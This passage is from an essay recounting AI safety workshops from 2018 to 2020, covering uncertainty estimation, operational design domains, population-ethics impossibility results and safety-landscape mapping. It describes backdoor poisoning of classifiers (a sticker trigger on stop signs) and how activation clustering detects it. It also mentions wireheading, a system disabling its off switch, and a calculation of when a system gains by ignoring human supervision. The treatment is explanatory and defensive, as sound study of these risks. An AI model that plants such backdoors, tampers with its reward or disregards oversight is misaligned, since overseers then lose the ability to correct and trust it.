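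The same boxes can help to monitor a system in use. An input that lands well inside an empty box, or well outside the cube, may be a sign of distributional shift. For a whole batch of inputs, Ashmore and Hill draw four nested boxes that contain roughly 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training data. This creates five zones with a fifth of the data in each. Suppose 100 new inputs fall into the zones in the numbers 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40. With a large training set, the standard chi-squared statistic is about

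(10² + 10² + 0² + 0² + 20²) / 20 = 30.

If the inputs came from the same source as the training data, a mismatch at least this large would occur about 5 times in a million, so the operators should investigate. But this number is not the probability that the system is out of scope, so it can't replace the 98% in the traffic-sign example. The monitor also checks only inputs, so it would miss a change in which answer is correct for a given input.

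The method works best with few measurements, so for now it suits a machine with ten sensor readings better than one with a camera. If 10,000 examples are spread evenly through the cube, a box that should contain ten of them has sides of length 0.001^(1/*d*), where *d* is the number of measurements. With three measurements the sides are 0.1 long, and with ten they are 0.5. For a small image of 1,000 pixels they are 0.993, so the box covers almost the full range of every pixel, and being in the same box is little evidence that two images are similar. Ashmore and Hill acknowledge the problem and suggest compressing images into fewer dimensions first.

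### What counts as a pedestrian

Most cameras on automated cars have to recognize people. Czarnecki and Salay, both at the University of Waterloo in Canada, treat this recognition as a form of measurement in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019), which they presented in Västerås and posted online the next year. An international guide for measurement laboratories advises against relying on accuracy, because nobody can know a quantity's true value exactly. Laboratories instead estimate the uncertainty of their measurements by identifying every source of error. Czarnecki and Salay want developers of automated cars to do the same.

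They would express safety requirements as limits on uncertainty. A hazard analysis would determine which facts the car needs, at what distance, how quickly and with how much confidence. The limits would depend on the situation. For example, a car must notice a large pothole to be safe, but slight roughness affects only comfort. The analysis would cover the car's operational design domain, which is the specified set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work.

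Six of their seven sources of uncertainty fit fairly well into the three groups used by Kläs and Vollmer. Labeling mistakes and limits in what the model has learned belong with model fit. Hidden or ambiguous objects and weak sensors belong with data quality. Gaps in the training situations and unfamiliar conditions on the road belong with scope.

The remaining source is the concept itself. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither in a vehicle nor riding. This definition leaves it unclear whether someone with one foot on a scooter counts. Six months before the workshop, an Uber test car in Arizona had killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. If the people who label training images disagree about such cases, the model learns from inconsistent examples. The test score also becomes less reliable. If two labelers disagree on 2% of images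 and one of them labels the entire test set, a model that scores 99.5% on it has partly learned that labeler's habits.

Developers can work on this validation problem before training begins, by measuring such disagreement and rewriting the definition. But Czarnecki and Salay offer no measurements, and they leave the question of how a safety case would use these uncertainties for later.

### Two groups asking different questions

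After a preliminary literature review, Alexandre Moreira Nascimento and eight colleagues from the University of São Paulo and Ericsson reported that AI researchers and safety researchers disagreed about whether AI makes self-driving cars safer or more dangerous. They described the two groups as having different "mindsets" and called for research to reduce the differences.

The full review followed a year later. Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Literature Review About the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, narrowed 4,870 search results to 59 relevant papers. By their classification, 48 of these (81%) presented AI as lowering safety risk and 11 (19%) as raising it.

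These figures are weaker evidence of a clash than they appear, because the two sets of papers dealt with different subjects. Of the 48 papers, 33 were about perception, navigation or control, such as detecting pedestrians or following a road. The 11 covered testing and estimating faults, ethics and policy, and whether people can depend on such systems. An engineer who builds a better pedestrian detector naturally describes it as an improvement, while a tester looks for what could go wrong. Both can be right, since a car might prevent the crashes that tired drivers cause and still introduce new ones.

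The review also counted papers rather than people, so it can't show what individual researchers believed. Its numbers support the narrower conclusion that far more of the papers were about adding AI to cars than about how to check it.

### Turku and the online conference

The second WAISE took place in Turku, Finland, on September 10, 2019. The new call for papers, WAISE (2019), moved standards and certification from 25th place to first in its list of topics, and negative side effects from first to eighth. The organizers dropped six topics: value alignment, goal alignment, the loss of values, weaponization, the trolley problem and scalable oversight. They added one, the choice between exploring new actions and exploiting familiar ones. Russell stayed on the steering committee, but Yampolskiy, Nitzberg and Boujemaa left. Alexander, Espinoza and the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum joined.

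dblp's *38th SAFECOMP Workshops 2019* (2019) lists 13 WAISE papers, again more than at any of the other workshops. Romanovsky, Troubitsyna and colleagues (2019), in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, give an acceptance rate for the five workshops together of 32 regular papers from 43 submissions. Sorted by title, five of the 13 concerned safety arguments, standards or certification. Four were on specifying, testing or verifying learned components, and three on uncertainty or monitoring.

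Several authors continued work they had begun in Västerås. Kläs and Lena Sembach introduced "uncertainty wrappers", which attach an uncertainty estimate to each of a model's answers based on the situation. Salay and Czarnecki proposed partial specifications. Nobody can define a pedestrian completely, but a developer can specify, for example, that no pedestrian is four meters tall. Koopman and three colleagues described a safety standard for fully autonomous vehicles, which formed the basis of the draft standard UL 4600.

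No title mentioned AGI or value alignment. The closest was a paper by Nascimento's group about the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare. Papers on ethics, human values and AGI had fallen from 5 of 17 in 2018 to 1 of 13. The list of accepted papers doesn't show whether reviewers rejected such work or nobody submitted it. The new call for papers encouraged it less, and since January 2019 researchers had also been able to send it to the SafeAI workshop at AAAI.

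Some members of the group were writing practical guidance at the same time. Alexander, Ashmore, Banks and others wrote the 66-page *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019) for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of practitioners.

In 2020 SAFECOMP moved from Lisbon to online because of the pandemic, and the third WAISE took place on September 15, the day before the main conference. *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (Casimiro, Ortmeier and colleagues, 2020) also lists a new workshop on safe distributed AI. The main conference accepted 29 of 116 papers, and 6 of the 29 formed a session on assuring systems that contain learned components. Habli and Ashmore, two of WAISE's first authors, each co-wrote one of the six. An official of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency gave a keynote on how regulators might certify machine learning, and the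 other two keynotes were about automated driving.

### A named system in a stated environment

Researchers at WAISE increasingly asked whether someone could argue, with evidence, that a learned component was acceptably safe in a particular system and environment. This definition of the problem prevailed. "Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings", the title of a 2020 paper by Habli and five colleagues, is a good example because it names a learned component, a task and a place.

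This definition covers more than breakdowns. *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, a University of York blog post on automated driving, warns that a function can meet its specification on faultless hardware and still create serious hazards. Russell's robot vacuum cleaner is a smaller example. The engineers had thus accepted part of the newer meaning of safety, that a working machine can be dangerous, and added a limit on risk.

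Deciding which risks are acceptable remains difficult, even for cars. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) starts from the industry's usual definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but lists complications such as negligence and risk transfer. For example, autonomous cars might reduce total deaths but kill more pedestrians.

General-purpose systems fit the definition badly. A chat model can answer a medical question, write a contract and edit a program. It has no operational design domain, and a team can't list the hazards of uses nobody has thought of yet. Someone who shared Bostrom's worries would add that an engineer who assesses one use at a time could miss a dangerous tendency that appears in all of them.

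The engineers answer that harm depends on what a model is connected to. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former safety adviser to the American government writes that a language model may produce nonsense, but a self-driving car can kill. On this view, a hospital that uses a chat model to draft letters for doctors to check needs a different safety case from one that lets the same model set insulin doses. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the approach to AI in public services by applying the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety.

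Engineers also have a precedent for components whose final use is unknown. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, a supplier can develop a part without a particular vehicle in mind by writing down its assumptions about how carmakers will use it. Each carmaker then has to check that those assumptions hold.

This answer is convincing for the hospital, which chooses the task and can restrict what the model does. It also works for a coding agent if its operator limits which files the agent can change. It works less well for a company that releases a model to the public. The company can write down its assumptions, but users choose the environments the model runs in, and most will never check whether the assumptions hold.

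## SafeAI: the workshop at AAAI, 2019 and 2020

Four months after the first WAISE, Huascar Espinoza helped run another workshop, SafeAI, this time at a conference for AI researchers. It took place in Honolulu on January 27, 2019, as one of 16 workshops at the annual meeting of AAAI, the society behind the 2009 Asilomar panel. Espinoza worked at CEA LIST, part of France's atomic energy commission. The other organizers were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's center for existential risk, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the technical university in Valencia and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin, which makes aircraft and weapons.

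SafeAI's *Call for Contributions* lists 18 topics, including four of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues named in 2016 (all but safe exploration). The organizers also asked for work on AGI, corrigibility, standards, certification and industrial experience. WAISE dropped scalable oversight and the loss of values from its call in 2019, but SafeAI included both topics in 2019 and 2020. Mario Gleirscher, then a visiting researcher at York, forwarded the new workshop's call to safety engineers on the system safety mailing list 12 days before the deadline.

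The organizers received 33 submissions and accepted 12 full papers and 10 short poster papers, according to Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019) in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*. (They give an acceptance rate of 39%, but 12 of 33 is 36%.) dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* lists 22 papers in the proceedings: the 12 full papers, nine posters and one paper by an invited speaker. The five sessions covered safe planning, AGI safety, automated driving, requirements and adversarial machine learning. In each session, the presenters gave short pitches and then answered questions as a panel.

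### Training data as a specification

In Västerås, Ashmore and Hill had treated training data as the source of a learned model's requirements. Banks and Ashmore took this further in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* by adapting the checks that engineers apply to written requirements. They identified nine areas in which developers need confidence in the data.

Ashmore elsewhere suggests listing the cases a requirement is meant to cover, then asking how the training data represents each one and how the tests address it. He warns that data on some system failures may be difficult, or even unethical, to obtain. For example, a carmaker can't disable the brakes near real pedestrians to collect data. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, still caution that traditional approaches to safety requirements may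 not apply well to machine learning.

If the data is the specification, anyone who can add to the data can change the specification. An attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a particular sticker, labeled as speed limit signs. The trained network then reads ordinary signs correctly but mistakes any stop sign with that sticker for a speed limit sign. This is called a backdoor, and tests on ordinary pictures won't reveal it.

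The IBM team that won the workshop's best paper award looked for backdoors by examining how a network reaches its answers. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network recognizes a genuine speed limit sign by its own features, but reaches the same answer for a poisoned picture by recognizing a stop sign and a sticker. Their method has four steps:

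1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run the same data through it and record the activations of its last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes its answer.
3. Take the examples with one label and compress each one's activations to 10 numbers.
4. Divide the examples into two groups with k-means, a procedure that assigns each example to the nearer of two centers.

K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the team still had to decide whether one of them was poisoned. Comparing the groups' sizes is quick but unreliable. One class of warning signs, about 30% of it poisoned, split 29 to 71, and the clean handwritten 4s split almost identically, 30 to 70. The warning signs also scored 0.09 on a standard measure of how distinct two groups are, whether or not they contained poison.

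Retraining worked better. The team removed one group, trained a new network on the rest and used it to classify the removed examples. They divided the number that received their original label by the number that received the most common other label. Suppose the removed group contains 100 images labeled as speed limit signs, and the new network classifies 2 as speed limit signs and 90 as stop signs. The score is 2/90, or about 0.02, and a score below 1 suggests that the group is poisoned. In the experiments, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups scored at least 3.54.

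The division into two groups was itself nearly perfect:

| Data | Trigger | Share poisoned | Examples sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Inverted pixels in a corner | 10% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs (LISA) | A sticky note on a stop sign | 15% and 33% | 100% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | The signature "travelerthehorse" | 10% | 100% |

Grouping the raw digit images instead of the network's activations sorted only 58.6% correctly. The team could also repair a network by giving the poisoned digits their true labels and training it further. This took 14 passes through the relabeled digits, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. Error rates fell from between 31% and 35% to under 2%.

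These results apply to attackers who can change the data but not the training process, and who use a fairly conspicuous trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in a small color photo.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a harder case. The experimenters took networks that nobody had poisoned and searched for patterns that still worked like triggers. When they mixed images carrying these patterns with clean ones, the measure of distinctness did not separate the mixed sets from purely clean sets, and many clean sets scored as more suspicious. The test is somewhat unfair to the IBM method, which looks for poisoned training data, because there was none here. But an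 unplanned trigger can be just as dangerous as a planned one, for example if a sticker hides a stop sign from a network.

### A robot that replans in the street

*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives a narrower meaning to "negative side effects", a term from the 2016 list. It describes a robot on a sidewalk that has a 10% chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. Planning for every possible outcome takes a long time, so programmers often use a reduced model that includes only the most likely one. A robot using such a model has no plan for being in the street, so if it slides there, it has to work out a new plan in traffic.

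Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this a negative side effect of the simplification. In their remedy, a person first specifies the states in which it is unsafe for the robot to stop and think. The program then estimates from sample runs how likely the robot is to reach one of those states from each position. Where the probability is at least 25%, the program uses the full model and plans for every outcome. Elsewhere it plans only for the most likely one. The program has to use the full model before the robot enters the street, because the extra detail is of little use once the robot is there.

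They tested the method on two standard planning problems and on the charging of electric cars, using four months of data from a university campus. In the four versions of the charging problem, the simplest model averaged between 12 and 20 unsafe replanning episodes, and the mixed model had none. The mixed model's costs were 5% to 11% above the best possible, compared with 28% to 39% for the simplest, although it saved less planning time. On one racetrack, the mixed model was less safe than a model that included two outcomes for every action, averaging 17 episodes compared with about 12.

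The 25% threshold would concern a safety engineer because a single fast move beside the street carries a 10% risk, which the robot might still ignore at that setting. Designers can lower the threshold, though this requires more computing, but the method has no rule for how far to lower it. The right level depends on how bad the accident would be, and the method treats all unsafe states the same.

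### Fifty entries for one car

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, asked what the developers of a self-driving car might forget. Developers usually make testing manageable by restricting the car to an operational design domain. The American road safety agency's guidance listed a few features of such a domain and ended with "other domain constraints". In Koopman and Fratrik's experience, the list of those other constraints could be very long.

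They sort what they have encountered into 50 entries along four axes. Eight concern the operating conditions, including regional differences such as blue stop signs. Seventeen concern objects and events, including funeral processions, low-flying aircraft and chairs people use to reserve parking spaces. Four concern the vehicle's maneuvers and modes, including its behavior in a car wash. The other 21 concern faults and limitations, such as a tanker half full of liquid or insects smashed on a sensor.

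The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Taking one entry from each axis gives 8 × 17 × 4 × 21, or 11,424 combinations, and most entries contain many separate items. For each combination, the developers have to show that the car handles it or declare it outside the intended conditions. If they exclude it, the car also has to recognize when it has left the intended conditions.

Dismissing a combination as unlikely is risky for a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, something that happens once in ten million miles will happen to one of them every three or four days.

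Koopman and Fratrik say that their lists are almost certainly incomplete and that handling every entry would still not show that a particular car is safe. They hoped companies would add to a shared public list, so that no company had to learn about a known danger from its own accident. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* repeats their list of operating conditions as guidance for developers.

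Later work has not fixed the underlying weakness. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, point out that people write operating domain descriptions from their own understanding of what varies, and that developers then use them to decide what data to collect and what to test. A factor nobody thought of can therefore be missing from both the training data and the tests. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025) still found many open challenges and few established methods.

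### Four worlds in a circle

Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that some specifications are impossible to complete. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so a system with one can rank any two outcomes. Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function.

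He relies on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares possible populations. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several attractive principles in this field contradict one another. One of his simpler theorems can be illustrated with four worlds, where any welfare above zero means a life worth living:

| World | Population |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 |
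| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, plus a million others at 1 |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

World B is at least as good as A, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. C is at least as good as B, because it replaces extreme inequality with equality and raises total welfare from about 1.1 million to 2 million. D is better than C, because everyone in it is happier. But many people believe that a flourishing population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, so A is at least as good as D. Together the four judgments imply that A is better than itself, and no assignment of numbers to the worlds can satisfy them all.

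Training a system on human judgments would not avoid the contradiction, because people who hold these principles will give contradictory answers. Combining several ethical theories into one score would not avoid it either. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, such as that D is better than A, but Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so deeply about it.

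He proposes that the system should be uncertain instead, and proves how uncertain it has to be. If it may answer "I can't compare these", it has to do so for at least two of the four comparisons. Declining to compare only A and D isn't enough, because the other three judgments still imply that D is better.

Alternatively, the system can assign a probability to each comparison. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/4. For a cycle of *n* steps, the largest is at least 1/*n*. The system could then act when one option is clearly more likely to be best and ask a person when the margin is small.

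The theorems are sound, but they don't establish what a system should do when it can't decide between actions. Eckersley lists waiting, asking for supervision, choosing at random and doing more research as options, and admits that none is ideal. A hospital system that can't decide which patient gets the last bed still affects both of them while it waits. He does not think the problem matters much for self-driving cars, because detecting pedestrians is a bigger problem for their engineers than choosing between them. It matters more for systems that allocate medical care or assess defendants, which already trade one person's welfare against another's.

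He ends with two conjectures about instrumental convergence, which he offers without proof. The first is that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that a powerful agent that is uncertain of its goal will not do so unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. One of his own suggestions weakens the second conjecture, because an agent that does research to resolve its uncertainty might want to gather resources to do so.

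### A proof, a test score and a checklist

WAISE brought AI researchers to a safety engineering conference, whereas SafeAI brought safety engineers to an AI conference. Koopman, Ashmore and a few others attended both. The program in Honolulu had a session on AGI safety and another on attacks, and its invited speakers included Ian Goodfellow, who had co-written the paper on photographed adversarial examples. Machine-learning researchers had another option in SafeML, a workshop held that May at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Goodfellow spoke there too, but its organizers planned no formal proceedings, whereas SafeAI published its papers.

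The host conference also affected what authors offered as evidence. A reader can check Eckersley's proof by hand. The IBM team released its method in an open-source toolbox, so anyone can rerun it and see whether it still finds the poisoned data. Koopman and Fratrik's list draws only on what they learned from a variety of vehicle projects, with no theorem or experiment to support it. A reader can test the list only by thinking of something it omits.

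Being easier to check doesn't make theorems and test scores better evidence that a system is safe. The IBM team's 99.97% applies to triggers the researchers chose themselves and doesn't measure how often an attacker would choose a subtler one. An assessor would need to know both that and what else could go wrong with the car before using the figure in a safety case. No experiment on handwritten digits can show what else could go wrong with a car.

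### New York, 2020

The second SafeAI took place in New York on February 7, 2020. Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020), in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*, report 45 submissions, up from 33. The organizers accepted two-thirds of them, 13 as full papers (29%), 2 as talks and 15 as posters. Three people had joined the organizers: Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, and John McDermid, a safety engineer at York. The organizers had also begun to map the field of AI safety and gave one of the five sessions to that work.

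The call hardly changed, but the papers did. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* lists 24, and sorting both years' papers by title gives this comparison:

| Subject | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, defenses and privacy | 6 | 2 |
| Agents' goals, side effects and control | 6 | 4 |
| Cars and robots | 4 | 3 |
| Requirements, assurance, standards and principles | 4 | 2 |
| Fairness and explanations | 1 | 5 |
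| Uncertainty, unfamiliar data and verification | 0 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 2 |

Some papers would fit in two rows. The fall in the first row may be partly due to competition from a separate workshop on privacy in AAAI's 2020 program.

Assurance had fewer papers than these four 2019 topics combined, but it now had its own session. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Colin Smith classified the ways a learned component can contribute to a hazard. Chiara Picardi, Ibrahim Habli and three colleagues presented reusable outlines for safety arguments, continuing earlier work on a system that helps diagnose retinal disease.

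Fairness was a new session topic. Kush Varshney co-wrote a paper on making decisions fairer when resources are limited. Botty Dimanov and three colleagues showed that a developer can train a model so that several explanation methods all fail to reveal its unfairness. An auditor who relied on those methods could approve a discriminatory model.

The papers on uncertainty were closer to the concerns of the engineers in Västerås. Mélanie Ducoffe and two colleagues presented a safety guarantee, which holds with high probability, for neural networks that replace slower calculations. Work on AI goals moved mostly to the posters, where Eckersley and Carroll Wainwright presented SafeLife, their game-like tests of side effects. Another poster was about when telling the truth is an AI system's best strategy in a debate.

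### How much the word could cover

By 2020, SafeAI's proceedings included papers on encrypted computation, face recognition and a collection of fake news. The organizers did not ask authors to say who could be hurt, or how badly. In the 2019 electric car experiments, the worst outcome was that an owner had to wait for more charge. That would probably not be a safety problem under Varshney's 2016 definition, which counts only harm above some threshold. The IBM paper would have fitted equally well in the 2019 conference's separate workshop on dependable and secure machine learning. Such a broad use of "AI safety" is little help to a carmaker deciding what to test first.

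In their opening remarks in New York, the organizers warned that any of the day's papers could probably be criticized harshly, since each had most likely missed some important issue (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). They asked for constructive criticism and argued that the community had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful. According to the SafeAI call, this was necessary because decisions about safety involve trade-offs that people can analyze only by considering the technical and ethical questions together.

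Koopman and Fratrik's list supports the organizers' view. The prize-winning research, on backdoor detection, is relevant mainly to two of the list's 50 entries, faulty training data and resistance to attack, so a carmaker that followed only that research would neglect the other 48.

Accepting papers on many subjects doesn't by itself connect those subjects. In 2019, the IBM team cited no work from safety engineering, and Koopman and Fratrik cited no machine-learning research, although both papers concerned whether a car's training data can be trusted. There were more connections between the two fields in 2020. Maximilian Henne and three colleagues used safety-related measures to compare machine-learning methods for estimating uncertainty, and Denney's group started from hazards and worked back to the learned component. Papers like these are better evidence for the organizers' approach than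 the range of subjects on the program.

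## AISafety at IJCAI and the attempt to map the field, 2019 and 2020

SafeAI's organizers had gathered many subjects under the name "AI safety" without explaining how they were related. Four of them, Espinoza, Huang, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, addressed this at another workshop, AISafety. It took place in Macao on August 11 and 12, 2019, alongside the international AI conference IJCAI. Their co-organizers were Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Freddy Lécué of the electronics company Thales, Xin Cynthia Chen and Richard Mallah. CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh's center in Cambridge, sponsored the workshop. The first day was for ordinary papers. On the second, the organizers began the AI Safety Landscape, a map of the whole field.

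### The program in Macao

IJCAI's *AISafety 2019* (2019), a call for papers, claimed that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are inadequate for learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy. SafeAI's call listed 17 of the same 18 topics but did not make this claim.

The claim is partly right. Engineers traditionally specify what a program must do and expect its behavior to stay the same, but nobody specifies how a neural network recognizes a pedestrian, and a system that keeps learning may change. Engineers can still ask what harm a wrong answer could do, however the system reached it. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues later took a more moderate position in *The Safety of Autonomy*, arguing that existing safety processes still work for autonomous systems but need new methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

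dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists 20 contributed papers and one invited talk. By title, nine of the 20 concerned an agent's goals, values or rewards. They included the work by Krakovna and colleagues on penalizing side effects, and a poster on wireheading, in which an agent raises its reward by tampering with the reward signal instead of doing its task. A month later in Turku, only one of WAISE's 13 papers dealt with ethics, human values or AGI. Macao also had a session on autonomous vehicles, and Franz Wotawa presented a poster on the importance of testing whole systems.

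Hossein Aboutalebi, Doina Precup and Tibor Schuster applied bandit methods to clinical trials. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. An adaptive trial has the same form, because doctors give more patients the treatment that has done better so far. It also faces the safe exploration problem described in 2016, since acting on too little evidence can expose more patients to the worse treatment. If one drug cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%, the worse drug has a 26% chance of having cured more patients after five have taken each.

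### A safety case that changes with the machine

The invited speaker was John McDermid, who directed the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, which studied the safety of autonomous systems. McDermid (2020), in *Assuring Autonomy*, says that some machines already make decisions without a person, such as kettles that switch themselves off. He thinks the difficulty comes when machines have to deal with open surroundings, complex decisions and uncertainty.

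In *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019) propose using machine learning to provide some of the evidence for a safety case, so that the case can change with the machine's behavior.

Suppose the engineers of a hospital delivery robot write a safety case that assumes people walk in the corridors. Once the robot is in service, it records what happens around it, and a learning program finds in these records that staff near the emergency department often run. The claim that the robot can always stop in time no longer has support, so the engineers slow the robot down in that corridor and revise the safety case. McDermid and his colleagues also suggested a separate monitor that checks a system's behavior against its safety limits.

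The proposal resembles letting a system update its own safety case, an idea that Bragg and Habli had called highly contentious a year earlier. It carries the same danger, because a robot that mistakes people for shelves will record them as shelves. Records from independent cameras, or checks by engineers, would reduce that danger.

Operating data can also refute a safety case much faster than they can support one, because a single collision may be enough to refute it. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures are rarer than the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour, the robots would have to run for about 30 million hours without such a failure. A thousand robots working day and night would need almost three and a half years. If their behavior changed during that time, the earlier hours would be weaker evidence about the new behavior.

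### What the Landscape was for

In *AI Safety Landscape*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wanted people in the field to agree on terms, what they already knew and what was missing. They expected to produce a series of workshop reports, which might later become a body of knowledge, a reference that sets out what members of a profession should know.

The second meeting took place on February 6, 2020, at Bloomberg's offices, the day before SafeAI in New York. The participants discussed an interactive online tool, though they weren't sure whether it should be a wiki. It would have different entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators, journalists and the public. For example, an engineer might start from a type of machine and find ways to test it, while a regulator might start from a type of harm. They also hoped it would lead to standards. The chairs had ten minutes at SafeAI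 to report on the project.

The participants thought the draft categories were missing policy and governance. They also asked whether to split the foundations category into theory and risk assessment, whether monitoring a running system belonged under architecture, and where to put interactions between machines. The organizers promised a second version.

### Three maps to build on

The participants also debated whether to start from an existing taxonomy or from scratch. The organizers had named three related projects, including a research landscape from the Future of Life Institute and the Body of Knowledge from McDermid's program at York. The institute's 2015 priorities had sorted technical work into verification, validity, security and control. The Body of Knowledge gives developers and regulators practical guidance, such as how to analyze the hazards of a robot that works beside people.

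The third, which DeepMind's safety researchers published in 2018, divides AI safety into three parts. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked in the York program, explains them in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). Specification covers what a system should do, including value alignment. Robustness covers how it copes with disturbances in its surroundings. Assurance covers monitoring and controlling it while it runs.

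Sorting four problems under each scheme shows how differently they work:

| Problem | 2015 priorities | DeepMind | York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car's training images contain no snow | Validity | Robustness | Defining the operating environment |
| A vacuum cleaner tips out dirt to collect it again | Validity | Specification | Hazard analysis |
| A system disables its off switch | Control | Assurance | Hazard analysis, if the team thinks of it |
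| A regulator has to approve a car | Law and ethics | None | Regulation |

DeepMind's scheme is the easiest to remember and separates two problems that "validity" combines, but it leaves out the regulator. York's guidance is the most useful to someone building a machine, although it depends on the team to imagine what the machine might do.

The schemes also use the word "assurance" differently. At York, it means producing justified confidence that a system is safe, and most of that work comes before the system enters service. DeepMind's researchers used it for monitoring and control during operation. An engineer searching a combined database for "assurance" would find both and might not notice the difference. The Landscape's organizers planned to link such terms, which seems more useful than inventing a fourth scheme.

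### Whether to include AGI

In New York, the participants noted that some AGI problems, such as value alignment and explainability, had counterparts in existing systems. But they also noted that AGI was still hypothetical and that some of its problems would not appear until much more powerful systems existed, so engineers and regulators might have little immediate use for them.

*AGI Safety Literature Review*, presented at IJCAI in 2018, provides good evidence for including AGI. Everitt, Lea and Hutter compared nine research agendas from eight organizations and found several recurring problems. Designers have to give a system the right goals, keep those goals stable, make sure it accepts correction, protect it from attack, prevent disasters while it learns and understand its decisions. Most of these problems also matter for a self-driving car.

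One idea in the review shows how research on AGI can apply to ordinary software. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the system acts without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If a person who always judges correctly can stop it, the bad outcome never happens and the expected value is 8. If the person is wrong with probability *e*, either way, the expected value is

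8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*.

The system therefore gains by accepting supervision if the person is wrong less than a third of the time, and does better by ignoring the person if they are wrong more often. Everitt and his colleagues report a debate about whether this behavior is desirable or a flaw. A coding agent that could ask before deleting a file faces the same calculation.

The case for leaving AGI out depends on whether solutions for current systems carry over to more powerful ones. A 2018 essay on the blog foldl.me points out that much work on current systems assumes its results will still be relevant to far more powerful ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), panelists at the SafeML workshop thought that near-term and long-term problems are often alike but that their solutions might not be.

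Everitt and his colleagues describe a way to keep a program from making fatal mistakes while it learns a game. A standard program makes around a million of them, such as jumping off a cliff. Researchers had a person label dangerous actions and trained a second network to block them. This prevented every fatal mistake in simple games and many in more complex ones. But the method relies on a person who can recognize danger, and a much more capable system might do something harmful that nobody had thought to label.

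The organizers had also made the decision harder by limiting the Landscape to "generally accepted knowledge". Everitt and his colleagues found little consensus on whether or when AGI would arrive. Surveys of AI researchers gave median dates between 2040 and 2061, and individual answers ranged from within a few years to never.

Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh's project at CSER, the Cambridge center, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, mapped risks by how general a system is, treating generality as a matter of degree. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) adds that researchers often study a safety problem in only one kind of AI. For example, most research on whether people can interrupt a system is about reinforcement learning.

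A map could therefore list, for each method, the kinds of system on which researchers had tested it. Readers could then see that the labeling method had worked in games, without anyone having to decide whether it would work for AGI. This would have been the better choice, and the case for it is stronger today because the line between specific and general systems is harder to draw now that one model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer.

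### Where ethics belongs

Some participants wanted to widen the top category to cover anything that makes a system trustworthy. The alternative was to split it, perhaps with ethics as a separate category.

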